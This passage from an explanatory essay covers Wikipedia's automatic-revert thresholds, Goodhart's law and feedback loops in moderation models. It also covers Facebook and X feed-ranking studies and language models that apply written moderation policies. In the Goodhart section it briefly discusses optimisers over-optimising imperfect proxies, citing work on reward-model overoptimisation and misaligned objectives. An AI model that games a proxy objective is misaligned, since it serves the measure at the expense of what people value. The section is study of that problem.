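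Seven participants wanted to keep accuracy high before considering anything else. The threshold that satisfies this preference also depends on the sample. In an ideally fitted model, accuracy peaks at a threshold of about 0.29 when half of the edits are damaging and about 0.91 when 4% are. Maximising accuracy can therefore produce a sensitive review filter or a cautious bot, depending on which edits the designer uses to measure it. A display that let users switch between the balanced sample and a day's real edits would at least show them this difference.

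Seven participants, four of them Wikipedians, also saw the model's harsher treatment of newcomers as natural and were not particularly worried about it. One thought it reasonable because Wikipedia wants more edits that look like the work of experienced users. Nine of the ten paid more attention to the two groups' editing ability than to the model's performance on them. But the researchers had balanced the sample within each group, so the newcomers' edits shown were damaging no more often than the veterans' edits. The higher false positive rate for newcomers meant that good edits got worse scores when newcomers made them. Eight participants found this difference easy to see, so the visualisation does not explain the lack of concern. People who see a trade-off clearly may still not regard it as a problem, particularly if they are not the ones harmed by it.

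### Who should set the threshold?

Smith and colleagues recommend giving human stakeholders the authority to choose thresholds, and Halfaker and Geiger think each volunteer community should choose its own. Automoderator, the Wikimedia Foundation's tool for automatic reverts, puts this into practice. A design note on Wikimedia Phabricator describes a moderator who wants settings "that my community has agreed on". Administrators enter the settings in the software.

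The foundation limits the thresholds administrators can enter. An early specification on Wikimedia Phabricator set the default to 1 and treated anything below 0.95 as 0.95, so that no community could accidentally set it far too low. This rule would have prevented PatruBOT's threshold. For the newer multilingual model, administrators can enter any number from 0.85 to 1. The foundation advises them to start high, such as at 0.99, and to lower the threshold as they check for mistakes. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Announce multilingual revert risk model for Automoderator at wikis already using Automoderator*, the foundation planned to offer this choice from 19 November 2025 but postponed it to 2026. According to the same task, Ukrainian Wikipedia used its local control to switch Automoderator off altogether after reviewing its false positives under the older model.

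One argument for local thresholds is that communities differ in how many mistakes they will tolerate. Another is that the same threshold can produce different error rates on different wikis, as a comparison in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Quantitative analysis comparing anti-vandalism bots and Automoderator* shows. Staff had estimated from Indonesian Wikipedia that a threshold of 0.87 would give an error rate of about 1%. They then tested it on 4,508 edits made on Simple English Wikipedia in the last week of January 2026. Automoderator would have reverted about 580 of them, while people and bots together had reverted only 509. Even if Automoderator had caught all 509, at least about 12% of its reverts would have been of edits that no person or bot had reverted. A staff member concluded that the estimate probably wasn't accurate for that wiki. A volunteer had already called the 1% figure unreasonable,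 based on experience with the same model on Romanian Wikipedia.

The phrase "false positive rate" makes these discussions harder because it has been used in two ways. Engineers working on the dashboard used it to mean the share of unreverted edits that the model flags. In the comparison of bots, it means the share of a bot's reverts that are mistaken. Suppose a wiki has 10,000 edits, 400 of them damaging, and a bot reverts half of the damaging ones. If 1% of the bot's reverts are mistaken, it wrongly reverts about two edits. If it reverts 1% of good edits, it wrongly reverts 96. An administrator who agrees to "1%" needs to know which rate the community is accepting.

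Local control also leaves out many of the people Automoderator reverts by mistake, who are often new and take no part in setting the threshold, whereas administrators are experienced editors. Some wikis also have hardly any administrators. A proposal on Wikimedia Phabricator would let trusted editors who work across many wikis, such as stewards, control Automoderator on small ones, and Phabricator lists a suggested starting threshold of 0.985. In a related Phabricator discussion, a participant suggested limiting the tool to about three reverts per editor per page each day, because a good-faith editor might find nobody on the wiki to help. That editor would also get the explanation in English if volunteers had not translated the tool's messages.

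Communities could instead state a limit in plain terms, such as no more than one mistaken revert in every 100 reverts, and engineers could find the threshold that meets it on that wiki. Newcomers could help set the limit without understanding scores, perhaps through a short survey of people the tool has reverted. On Spanish Wikipedia, Automoderator has now replaced SeroBOT, the more cautious successor to PatruBOT, and the wiki probably has enough edits for this approach.

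The limit would be harder to check on smaller wikis. If reviewers find no mistakes in 300 randomly chosen reverts, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all reverts are mistaken. The existing bot on Simple English Wikipedia made about 32 reverts in the week that staff examined, so collecting 300 would take more than two months. Tahitian Wikipedia had 83 usable edits in about a year, too few for this check, so whoever set its threshold would have to rely on evidence from other wikis.

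## What happens when a system is optimised against an imperfect measure?

Checking 300 reverts by hand measures how a wiki's threshold performs now, but that performance can change once people rely on the threshold, because vandals, patrollers and engineers adjust to whatever the system measures. The general problem is known as Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people try to use it for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with the later, better-known version: a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure.

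### Four ways for a measure to fail

The slogan covers several different problems. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four, which often occur together.

Regressional failure comes from noise. If a measure equals the goal plus some random error, anyone who picks the highest values also picks lucky errors. Suppose a team tests 50 versions of a vandalism model on the same few hundred edits and keeps the best. If luck varies as much as real quality, and both follow a bell curve, a version that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better. The chosen version is still probably better than most of the others. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this happens with any inexact measure. But *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest variant to beat, since a team that knows how noisy its test is can discount the result.

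Extremal failure happens when the relationship between a measure and the goal holds in the ordinary range but not beyond it. Among patrollers who check between 10 and 60 edits an hour, the faster ones may well catch more vandalism, but someone who checks 600 an hour isn't reading the edits. A wiki that chose its best patrollers by speed would end up with people outside the range in which speed predicts how much vandalism they catch.

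Causal failure happens when someone changes the measure without changing the goal. Patrollers revert editors with user pages less often, partly because people who create one tend to be experienced. If a wiki automatically created a page for every newcomer, their edits would be no better and the pages would stop being a useful sign of experience. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from language model training. If good answers are longer only because they contain more information, rewarding length produces longer answers but not better ones.

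Adversarial failure involves other people with their own goals. A vandal who knows that a classifier trusts experienced accounts can correct fifty spelling mistakes before vandalising a page. Sometimes the organisation itself creates the incentive. In one story, which may be invented, British officials in India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras. Similarly, a wiki that gave patrollers awards based on how many edits they reverted would encourage them to revert borderline edits.

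The damage from extra optimisation depends partly on how often the measure is badly wrong. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a measure that equals the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, harder optimisation mostly brings smaller gains. If huge errors are more common than huge true values, a higher score goes with a lower true value among the highest-scoring items.

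### Measures that leave something out

A measure can also be accurate as far as it goes and still omit things that people value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out when this becomes costly. They make these assumptions:

- People value several attributes of the world, and more of any of them is better.
- The attributes draw on shared resources, so nobody can increase all of them without limit.
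- The objective includes some of the attributes but not all.
- The optimiser keeps improving the objective until it approaches the highest value the resources allow.

The paper's first theorem is that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. The proof is that if an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it a little, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the objective and get a higher score, so the process would not have settled.

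That might be harmless if the minimum is tolerable. The second theorem gives the condition under which it isn't. Roughly, if going too far in any direction leads to an impossible or undesirable state, then optimising any incomplete objective eventually pushes total value below any given level, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Diminishing returns are a common reason for the condition to hold. In an invented example, a wiki's reviewers split 100 hours a week between checking edits quickly and guiding newcomers. The value of each activity is the square root of the hours spent on it, so four times the hours bring twice the value. The wiki's objective includes only speed.

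| Hours on speed | Hours on guidance | Value of speed (measured) | Value of guidance (not measured) | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 4.5 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 4.5 | 13.4 |
| 95 | 5 | 9.7 | 2.2 | 12.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |

Moving the first 30 hours from guidance to speed raises both the measure and the total. Each hour after that still raises the measure but lowers the total. The last five hours add about 0.3 to speed and reduce guidance by 2.2. A coordinator who looked only at the measured column would see steady progress down the table.

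The total stops at 10 here because guidance can't fall below zero. The loss would be larger if neglected newcomers left and the wiki had fewer reviewers a few years later.

The most doubtful assumption is that the attributes always compete. If newcomers who get help make fewer mistakes the following month, some guidance saves checking time, and an optimiser with a long enough time horizon would keep that guidance but no more. A better classifier doesn't remove the problem either, because an objective that includes only speed would put all the reviewer hours it frees back into speed.

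### Models that learn from their own flags

Reverts are an imperfect measure of damage, and a classifier can make them less accurate. When a model flags an edit, a patroller becomes more likely to revert it. Engineers then train the next model on the page history, which includes that revert, so the new model learns partly from its predecessor's flags.

Suppose two kinds of edits are equally good, and patrollers working without flags would revert 6% of each. By chance in sampling, the first model scores one kind just above the flagging threshold and the other just below it. If flags have the effect that TeBlunthuis and colleagues measured at the lowest threshold on English Wikipedia, patrollers now revert 17% of the flagged kind and still 6% of the other. A second model trained on these reverts learns that the flagged kind is nearly three times as risky. It also passes tests on new reverts,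 because they show the same difference.

The loop also works in the other direction. Patrollers who start with the highest-scoring edits may never reach the lowest-scoring ones, so damage that the model misses is more likely to survive. Surviving edits then become examples of acceptable ones.

ORES had some protection against this, as TeBlunthuis and colleagues note, because its training data included edits that volunteers had judged without seeing who made them. The revert risk models, which learn from reverts, are more exposed. Automoderator could make the problem worse if engineers kept its automatic reverts in the training data, because the next model would then learn from its predecessor's decisions on edits that nobody had read.

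To break the loop, engineers need labels that don't depend on flags. They can draw edits at random, including edits that no model flagged and nobody reverted, and ask volunteers to judge them without seeing the model's score or what happened next. Wikibench's labels are only partly independent of flags, because they cover edits that patrollers were already looking at, and patrollers may have found some of those edits through flags.

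Because damage is rare, a random sample has to be large. Engineers can label fewer edits by sampling one in 10 of the high-scoring edits and one in 1,000 of the rest, then weighting them by 10 and 1,000 respectively in training. The weights correct for the uneven sampling as long as every edit has some chance of selection, although the few edits with large weights make the result noisier. A wiki could also hide flags on a random 2% of edits and learn only from the reverts in that group. Some damage would stay up longer, and the labels would still reflect patrollers' ordinary biases, but the flags would no longer affect them.

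### Facebook's meaningful interactions

Social media ranking has the same structure on a much larger scale, and leaked documents make Facebook the best-documented large case. In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that he was changing product teams' goal from focusing on relevant content to "helping you have more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). As a proxy for such interactions, Facebook would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and show those posts higher in the News Feed, according to Mosseri's *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018).

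*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports the points Facebook gave to different interactions, based on internal documents obtained by the Wall Street Journal. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a significant comment, message or reshare was worth 30. Multipliers depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

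Facebook took some care over this translation. It adjusted the weights using surveys of more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful, according to a report carried by the broadcaster KEYT. Respondents cared more about who they interacted with than about the type of interaction. But the formula could distinguish a comment that consoled a friend from one that insulted a stranger only through the multipliers.

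BuzzFeed's chief executive complained to Facebook about what the change rewarded. One of the company's posts, a list of things white people are "guilty of saying", drew 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If all of those comments counted as significant, they were worth as much as 480,000 likes before any multipliers. BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic and had an interest in complaining, but Facebook's own researchers reached similar conclusions, finding that misinformation and toxic content were unusually common among reshares. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%.

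The change also did some of what Facebook intended. Time spent on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, and the decline in comments slowed. Users found posts shared by close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. Hagey and Horwitz report that Facebook also had a less public motive, which was its fear that people would leave because they had been interacting less. The documents record what employees and political parties believed was happening rather than a controlled measurement of the effect on politics. A Facebook spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed.

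Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, reconstructed for the Washington Post how Facebook changed the weights of emoji reactions. In 2017 Facebook counted every reaction, including "angry", as five likes. It cut this to four in 2018 and to one and a half in 2020. In September 2020 it set "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the Post's headline singled out anger when Facebook had weighted all the new reactions equally. The totals support that objection. Users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week and "like" 63 billion times, so even at five points each, angry reactions would have added only about 3% to the points from likes. Angry reactions mattered because they were concentrated on particular posts, with low-quality news and misinformation drawing far more of them.

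Merrill and Oremus also report that an average Facebook post scored a few hundred points, but a few posts reached a billion. Facebook's penalty for a harmful post could halve its score, which made no practical difference to a post with a billion points. People had also learned to exploit the formula. Until 2020, a comment containing only a full stop counted as 15 likes.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

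The Facebook documents don't show what users would have chosen for themselves. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of this on Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 users, the researchers collected the first ten tweets in the engagement-based timeline, which ranked tweets by predicted actions such as replies and retweets, and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order.

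The table gives the difference between the engagement timeline and the chronological one, in standard deviations of the ratings.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
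| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets selected for engagement, so engagement had some value as a proxy for what they wanted. It failed on political tweets, where people react to things they would rather not see. A team that checked only the overall average would have missed this failure.

Milli and colleagues then selected the ten tweets each person most wanted to see from the roughly 20 that person had rated. This timeline was less angry, partisan and hostile. But almost all the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents, and almost all the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Stated preferences are therefore an imperfect measure too, at least for anyone who values exposure to opposing views.

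The pool was small, and engagement ranking had selected about half of it, so it may have contained few civil tweets from opponents. When Milli and colleagues used hostility to break ties between equally wanted tweets, they avoided the increase in one-sided content. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found that young adults who arranged their own news feeds were exposed to opposing views about as much as they would have been with an engagement-maximising feed.

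### Experiments over weeks and months

A snapshot of 20 tweets can't show what a ranking does over time. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X (formerly Twitter) to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. It had no detectable effect on affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one.

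Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on political views. Gauthier and colleagues attribute part of this asymmetry to the algorithm having led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. This resembles the loop in moderation, because the ranking changes the behaviour from which later feeds are built. The chronological timelines in the earlier Twitter audit may therefore already have reflected years of algorithmic ranking, a limitation that Milli and colleagues acknowledge.

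Platforms seem able to pursue other objectives without losing much engagement. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 American election. Five alternative rankings promoted content such as reliable news or posts that appeal to both parties. On average, these rankings reduced the gap in people's feelings towards the two parties by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X.

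These effects are small, and most of the ten preregistered outcomes didn't detectably change. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The extension worked only on desktop computers and could not change what other people posted, so a platform that adopted such a ranking might see larger effects. The new rankings also depend on proxies. Two used scores from Perspective API, and two used a language model to judge what would surprise or interest people in both parties.

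### Value capture

Goodhart's law describes cases where people still want the original goal but their measure no longer tracks it. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a different problem, value capture, in which people stop wanting the original goal. Someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and that version comes to dominate their reasoning. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) begins with a couple on a European holiday who refused to go to the opera because it would not add enough steps to their Fitbits.

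Nguyen argues that clear numbers have an advantage because they are easy to use in private reasoning and to defend in public. His objection to adopting them as values is mainly about autonomy. People normally adjust their values in light of their own experience and their community's needs, and someone who takes a ready-made metric "off the rack", in Nguyen's phrase, gives up that work.

A Wikipedian who joined to write about local history may likewise start watching her edit count, and a patroller may come to judge an evening by the number of reverts. Organisations also seem prone to putting a measure ahead of its purpose. In 2020 Facebook's integrity team proposed a wider reduction in the boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. Hagey and Horwitz quote an internal memo reporting that Zuckerberg refused to launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".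 Facebook had introduced MSI, its measure of meaningful social interactions, to serve people's well-being, but now would not accept a material loss in MSI to improve the feed. Commercial interest could explain this equally well, since MSI also tracked activity on the platform.

People can adopt a numerical target without losing sight of what they value. A volunteer may decide to review ten edits a day because the target keeps her going, and drop it when it stops helping. This would be value capture only if she came to pursue the number in place of the values it was meant to serve.

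People who have worked with a metric for years may sincerely name it when designers ask them in an interview what they value. The designers would then mistake their own earlier objective for an independent finding. Newcomers and people who have left may be better informants on this point.

### Limited optimisation with checks

In the 100-hour example, optimising a measure that ignored guidance still improved the wiki until reviewers had moved 30 hours. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) argues more generally that the mechanisms behind Goodhart's law don't make every proxy harmful. The effect depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment, so designers should test a proxy under the pressure it will face. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that even an objective that conveys little about what people want can improve on the present situation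 if the optimiser's capabilities are limited enough, a result it calls Goldilocks' law.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies within their model. One is to hold the omitted attributes fixed, such as by reserving some hours for guidance and optimising the rest. The other is to revise the objective regularly so that it favours whatever currently brings the most value per unit of resources. At the start of the example, another hour on speed adds about 0.11 and an hour less on guidance loses about 0.06, so the coordinator should increase speed. At 50 hours each, the two are equal and the coordinator should stop. Regular revision works only if the system changes slowly compared with how often people check it, and if it doesn't waste resources. Without a guarantee that it won't waste resources, the only sure way to avoid a loss in their model is to switch the optimiser off immediately.

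The coordinator needs to know something about guidance, which the wiki left out because it was hard to measure. A rough check may be enough, though, because she only needs to know whether another hour spent on speed is still worthwhile. She could ask 50 newcomers each month whether anyone had helped them. The answers would be too rough for precise optimisation, but a steep fall in the number saying yes would be easy to notice.

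Checks on a metric should also look at groups of users separately. *PROXIMA* (2026) presents a method for finding groups for which a quick metric is misleading even though it looks reliable overall. On Wikipedia, a falling revert rate could mean that veterans are editing better while newcomers are giving up.

Facebook had a check of this kind. In surveys in the summer of 2018, within months of the change, many users said their feeds had got worse. The company kept some weight on angry reactions for another two years. Merrill and Oremus report that when it removed them from the formula, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and were as active as before.

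## Do written policies for language models avoid the translation?

After users complained, Facebook took about two years to remove angry reactions from its ranking formula. Staff could change a platform's rule in an afternoon if it were a plain sentence that a machine could apply directly. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes this newer approach to moderation, drawing on work at Spotify. The platform gives a language model its written policy together with a post, and the model judges whether the post breaks the policy. Nobody has to label thousands of examples for each rule. This seems to remove the proxy, the labels and the loss function from the chain, which would leave stakeholders with a text they can read and argue about.

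### One comment, from policy to verdict

Suppose the newcomer who broke the table finds a message on her discussion page: "Did you even look at the article after you wrecked it? Go and practise somewhere else." Her wiki has a two-sentence policy: "Remove comments that harass other editors. Criticism of an edit is allowed."

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two free-to-download models trained for this kind of task. Each model takes the policy and the comment, writes out its reasoning and gives a verdict. The verdict might be that the comment criticises an edit and can stay, or that telling a newcomer to go elsewhere is harassment. The developer decides what happens after the verdict. If the community dislikes the result, it can add "Telling someone to leave counts as harassment" to the policy, and the new rule applies to the next comment without retraining.

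Human labels still affect the verdict, but at an earlier stage. gpt-oss-safeguard is based on Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained on policy-labelling tasks and rewarded for matching the correct judgements of human experts. A wiki that uses such a model therefore also adopts those experts' ways of interpreting a policy, though the people who run the wiki don't know who the experts were or how they would have interpreted the word "harass".

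### Wording and examples

Palla and colleagues tested how much the wording of a policy matters. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, sort 2,115 playlist requests under several versions of a policy with nearly the same meaning. Moderators at a music platform had already sorted the requests into categories such as hate, self-harm and "not violating". The model was most accurate with a version that used sections and bullet points, and least accurate with a wordy one.

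Two versions, one with altered punctuation and one with tighter phrasing, were almost equally accurate (78.9% and 79.0%) but gave different verdicts on some requests. Since each was wrong about 21% of the time, they could have disagreed on up to 42% of requests.

Models usually moderate better when given a more detailed policy. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) collected 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky and varied how much of Bluesky's policy they gave each model. With only the names and short definitions of the labels, the models flagged far too many posts. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the flagging and raised F1, a score that combines precision and recall, by up to 25%. But Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators follow, so the researchers used those of Hive, the company whose software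 assigns some of Bluesky's labels automatically, which means the models were partly applying a supplier's translation of Bluesky's values.

The researchers also tried replacing the detailed rules with about 100 example posts, most of them past Bluesky decisions. For the best model, typical examples of each label worked about as well as the full policy (an F1 of 0.59 against 0.60). Examples chosen for their similarity to the post under review made the models flag too many posts. So whoever picks the examples is still labelling, and each choice matters more with 100 examples than with thousands.

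Engineers at the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu rely entirely on examples. In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) object that a language model can give different verdicts on the same post under the same prompt. In their system, a model summarises each post in a fixed format. Software then finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of about 40,000 and decides the verdict by a vote among those that are similar enough. When the policy changes, staff relabel cases instead of rewriting a prompt. In the researchers' test data, one policy change altered the labels of 10,000 of 50,000 posts. With this method, the platform can show a user which precedents decided their case. But the method depends on a large labelled dataset, which written policies were supposed to make unnecessary.

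### What the model brings to the words

A short definition leaves much of the interpretation to whoever applies it. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) quotes the definition of harassment in OpenAI's moderation service, which covers content that "expresses, incites, or promotes harassing language towards any target". The definition is nearly circular, so the model has to rely on whatever sense of "harassing" it acquired in training.

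Different models learn different senses of the words a policy uses. In the Bluesky study, the open models Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 received the same policy of about 3,000 words and agreed on most posts. But Gemma labelled a crude insult to Christ "intolerance", while Qwen labelled it "rude". When asked to cite the rules behind their verdicts, the two models together left about 40% of the 177 rules uncited. On posts where they disagreed, they also tended to cite different rules.

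Two of the researchers then judged which model had made the better decision each time the models disagreed. Their agreement was low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.27 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Some of the inconsistency therefore comes from the policy rather than the models, since people who study moderation also read it differently.

Chance and Chang chose a harder test, slurs that members of the targeted group also use with pride or affection. At least five members of the relevant community judged each of 300 posts. Eight AI systems agreed poorly with the majority judgment (kappas between −0.10 and 0.30). About 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed sense, so always answering "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only two systems did better, and only after the researchers added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. For the n-word,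 nearly every system agreed with the community less often than would be expected by chance.

The added definitions improved F1 for four systems and lowered it for two. Their effect on the explanations was more uniform, as the models repeated the definitions' vocabulary whichever way they decided. Most of the systems were older, such as GPT-4o, and newer models may do better. But a post often doesn't show who is speaking, and a definition can't supply that information.

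Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, asked how often a written policy changes the verdict a model would have given without one. Two small models judged 500 medical claims and 500 tweets without a policy, then judged them again under a more permissive policy and a more restrictive one. The policies reversed between 10% and 80% of the verdicts they were meant to challenge.

The study supports the view that models start with leanings of their own, but it probably overstates how firmly they hold to them. The lowest figure comes from a stricter medical policy, under which one model removed only 10% of the claims it had previously allowed. The researchers counted every allowed claim as a conflict with the stricter policy, including well-supported claims that the policy also allows, so some of what they call inertia is the model correctly applying the policy.

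### Thresholds, costs and tests

Applying a written policy can still require a threshold. Google's ShieldGemma outputs the probability that a post violates a written policy, and Chance and Chang treated anything above 0.5 as a violation. When they added a statement that reclaimed language is allowed, the average probability fell by 0.13 for posts using reclaimed language but also by 0.06 for derogatory posts, so the new wording had partly the same effect as raising the threshold.

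Checking every post against a written policy is expensive, so platforms are likely to filter posts first, which adds another threshold. Applying the full Bluesky policy to the 4,000 test posts with Google's Gemini 3.5 cost about $49. Majumdar and colleagues recorded 1.14 billion Bluesky posts in ten months, or nearly 4 million a day, so checking all of them at that price would cost more than $45,000 a day. For subjects such as self-harm, OpenAI uses small trained classifiers to pick out relevant content for Safety Reasoner to examine, so the written policy is never applied to anything the classifiers miss.

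The Bluesky study gives the clearest comparison with a system already in use. The table covers a random sample of 1,000 posts, and every prompt included the full policy.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky's own moderation | 100% | 12% | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.5 | 55% | 67% | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 42% | 67% | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 | 31% | 58% | 0.41 |
| Llama 4 | 30% | 83% | 0.44 |
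| Llama Guard 4 | 16% | 50% | 0.24 |

Only 2.7% of the sample was unsafe, so recall depends on about 25 posts, and small differences between the models could be chance. The gap between Gemini and Bluesky's own system is too large for that. Whether Gemini moderates better depends on how much harm mistaken flags do. Every post that Bluesky's system flagged in the sample was unsafe, but nearly half of Gemini's flags were wrong, which would mean roughly 50,000 mistaken flags a day at Bluesky's volume.

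Llama Guard is a version of Llama 4 that Meta trained further to detect a fixed list of harms. It did worse than the ordinary Llama 4 even with Bluesky's policy in the prompt. The specialised training seems to have made it less responsive to other rules.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes an internal test in which gpt-oss-safeguard had to apply several policies to each text at once. A mistake on any policy made the whole answer count as wrong. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard was correct on 46% of texts and Safety Reasoner on 52%. If there were ten policies and the errors were independent, 46% overall would mean about 93% on each policy. OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard.

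There is less evidence on whether the verdicts match what a policy's writers meant. OpenAI compares its models' verdicts with its own reference labels, which probably come closest to the writers' intent. Palla and colleagues used moderators' labels. Majumdar and colleagues labelled the Bluesky posts themselves, although they neither wrote nor enforce the policy. They would like expert moderators to add judgements.

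There is also little evidence on how well these models apply policies in different languages. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages, but it used general-knowledge questions in a chat and cautions that this doesn't directly measure how well the model applies a policy. The larger model's best score was 84% in German and 60% in Yoruba. A gap that wide is a good reason for a small Wikipedia to run its own test before using the model.

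OpenAI itself is the best-documented user. Its Safety Reasoner checks the output of its image and video generators and is one of the safeguards for GPT-5. In some launches, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing power. OpenAI often starts a launch with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns about the risks, which would be slow with a classifier that needed retraining each time. Discord helped test gpt-oss-safeguard before its release, but that doesn't show that Discord deployed it. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) discusses what might happen in volunteer communities but does not report an actual case.

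### Ranking by a political-science scale

Written instructions can also put a value into a ranking formula. Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, began with a survey measure of anti-democratic attitudes. It has eight parts:

- hostility towards the other party
- approval of undemocratic practices
- approval of violence for partisan ends
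- willingness to back undemocratic candidates
- dislike of cooperation between the parties
- distrust of other people
- reluctance to mix with the other party's supporters
- a biased reading of politically charged facts

The researchers turned each part into instructions for rating how much a post promotes that attitude. People rated a set of political posts, and GPT-4 then rated posts using the same instructions. The two sets of total scores had a rank correlation of 0.75.

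The first experiment involved 1,380 American partisans. One group saw no feed, and the rest spent about seven minutes on a mock feed of 60 political posts. People whose feed put the most anti-democratic posts at the bottom showed less animosity towards the other party than people whose feed ranked posts by engagement. The difference was about 5 points on a 101-point scale, or a quarter of a standard deviation. A second experiment with 558 people used GPT-4's scores and found an effect of the same size.

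A plain chronological feed did as well as the one built on human ratings, though, and people who saw no feed showed 8 points less animosity than the engagement group. The new ranking therefore seems to have avoided some of the harm of engagement ranking without improving on the much simpler chronological feed. None of the feeds changed people's support for undemocratic practices, such as ignoring unfavourable court rulings.

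In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) applied the method to real feeds on X during the 2024 American presidential campaign. A browser extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which marked any political post that expressed at least four of the eight attitudes. The extension moved marked posts down for one group and added more of them near the top for another. Each group had its own control group. "We didn't remove anything," Jia told Northeastern University, citing concerns about censorship.

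The experiment had 1,256 participants and lasted ten days, with no change to the feed for the first three. According to the 2024 preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, people who saw fewer marked posts ended up 2.1 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1). People who saw more ended up 2.5 points cooler (0.2 to 4.8). Those who saw fewer also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey. The researchers detected no change in reposts, likes or time on the site.

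Piccardi and colleagues compare these effects to about three years of rising polarisation in the United States. The evidence is weaker than that comparison suggests, because both intervals nearly reach zero and the last measurement was taken the day after the experiment. Still, the two effects are in opposite directions, as expected if the posts caused them. Stray and colleagues, who tested their rankings for up to six months, also found a small effect.

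It is less clear that the scale captures democratic values. The original survey measures what a person believes, whereas the new score estimates what a post promotes. The cut-off also gives all eight attitudes equal weight, so a post that only endorsed violence would stay where it was, while one that expressed four milder kinds of hostility would move down. Nor does the scale distinguish deserved hostility from undeserved hostility. An angry post about a politician who had tried to overturn an election might score badly and still be worth reading. Before the intervention, the model marked a third of the political posts that participants saw, so a platform that adopted this ranking would push down a lot of political speech.

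The outcomes so far also support the scale better as a measure of partisan hostility than as a measure of a post's effect on democracy. These rankings changed how warmly people felt towards opponents, but Jia and colleagues found no change in support for undemocratic practices, and Stray and colleagues found none in support for partisan violence. Stray and colleagues also note that some scholars see little evidence that dislike of the other party leads to either. Seven minutes may be too short to change deeper attitudes, but six months is not obviously so.

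### Readable rules and an opaque reader

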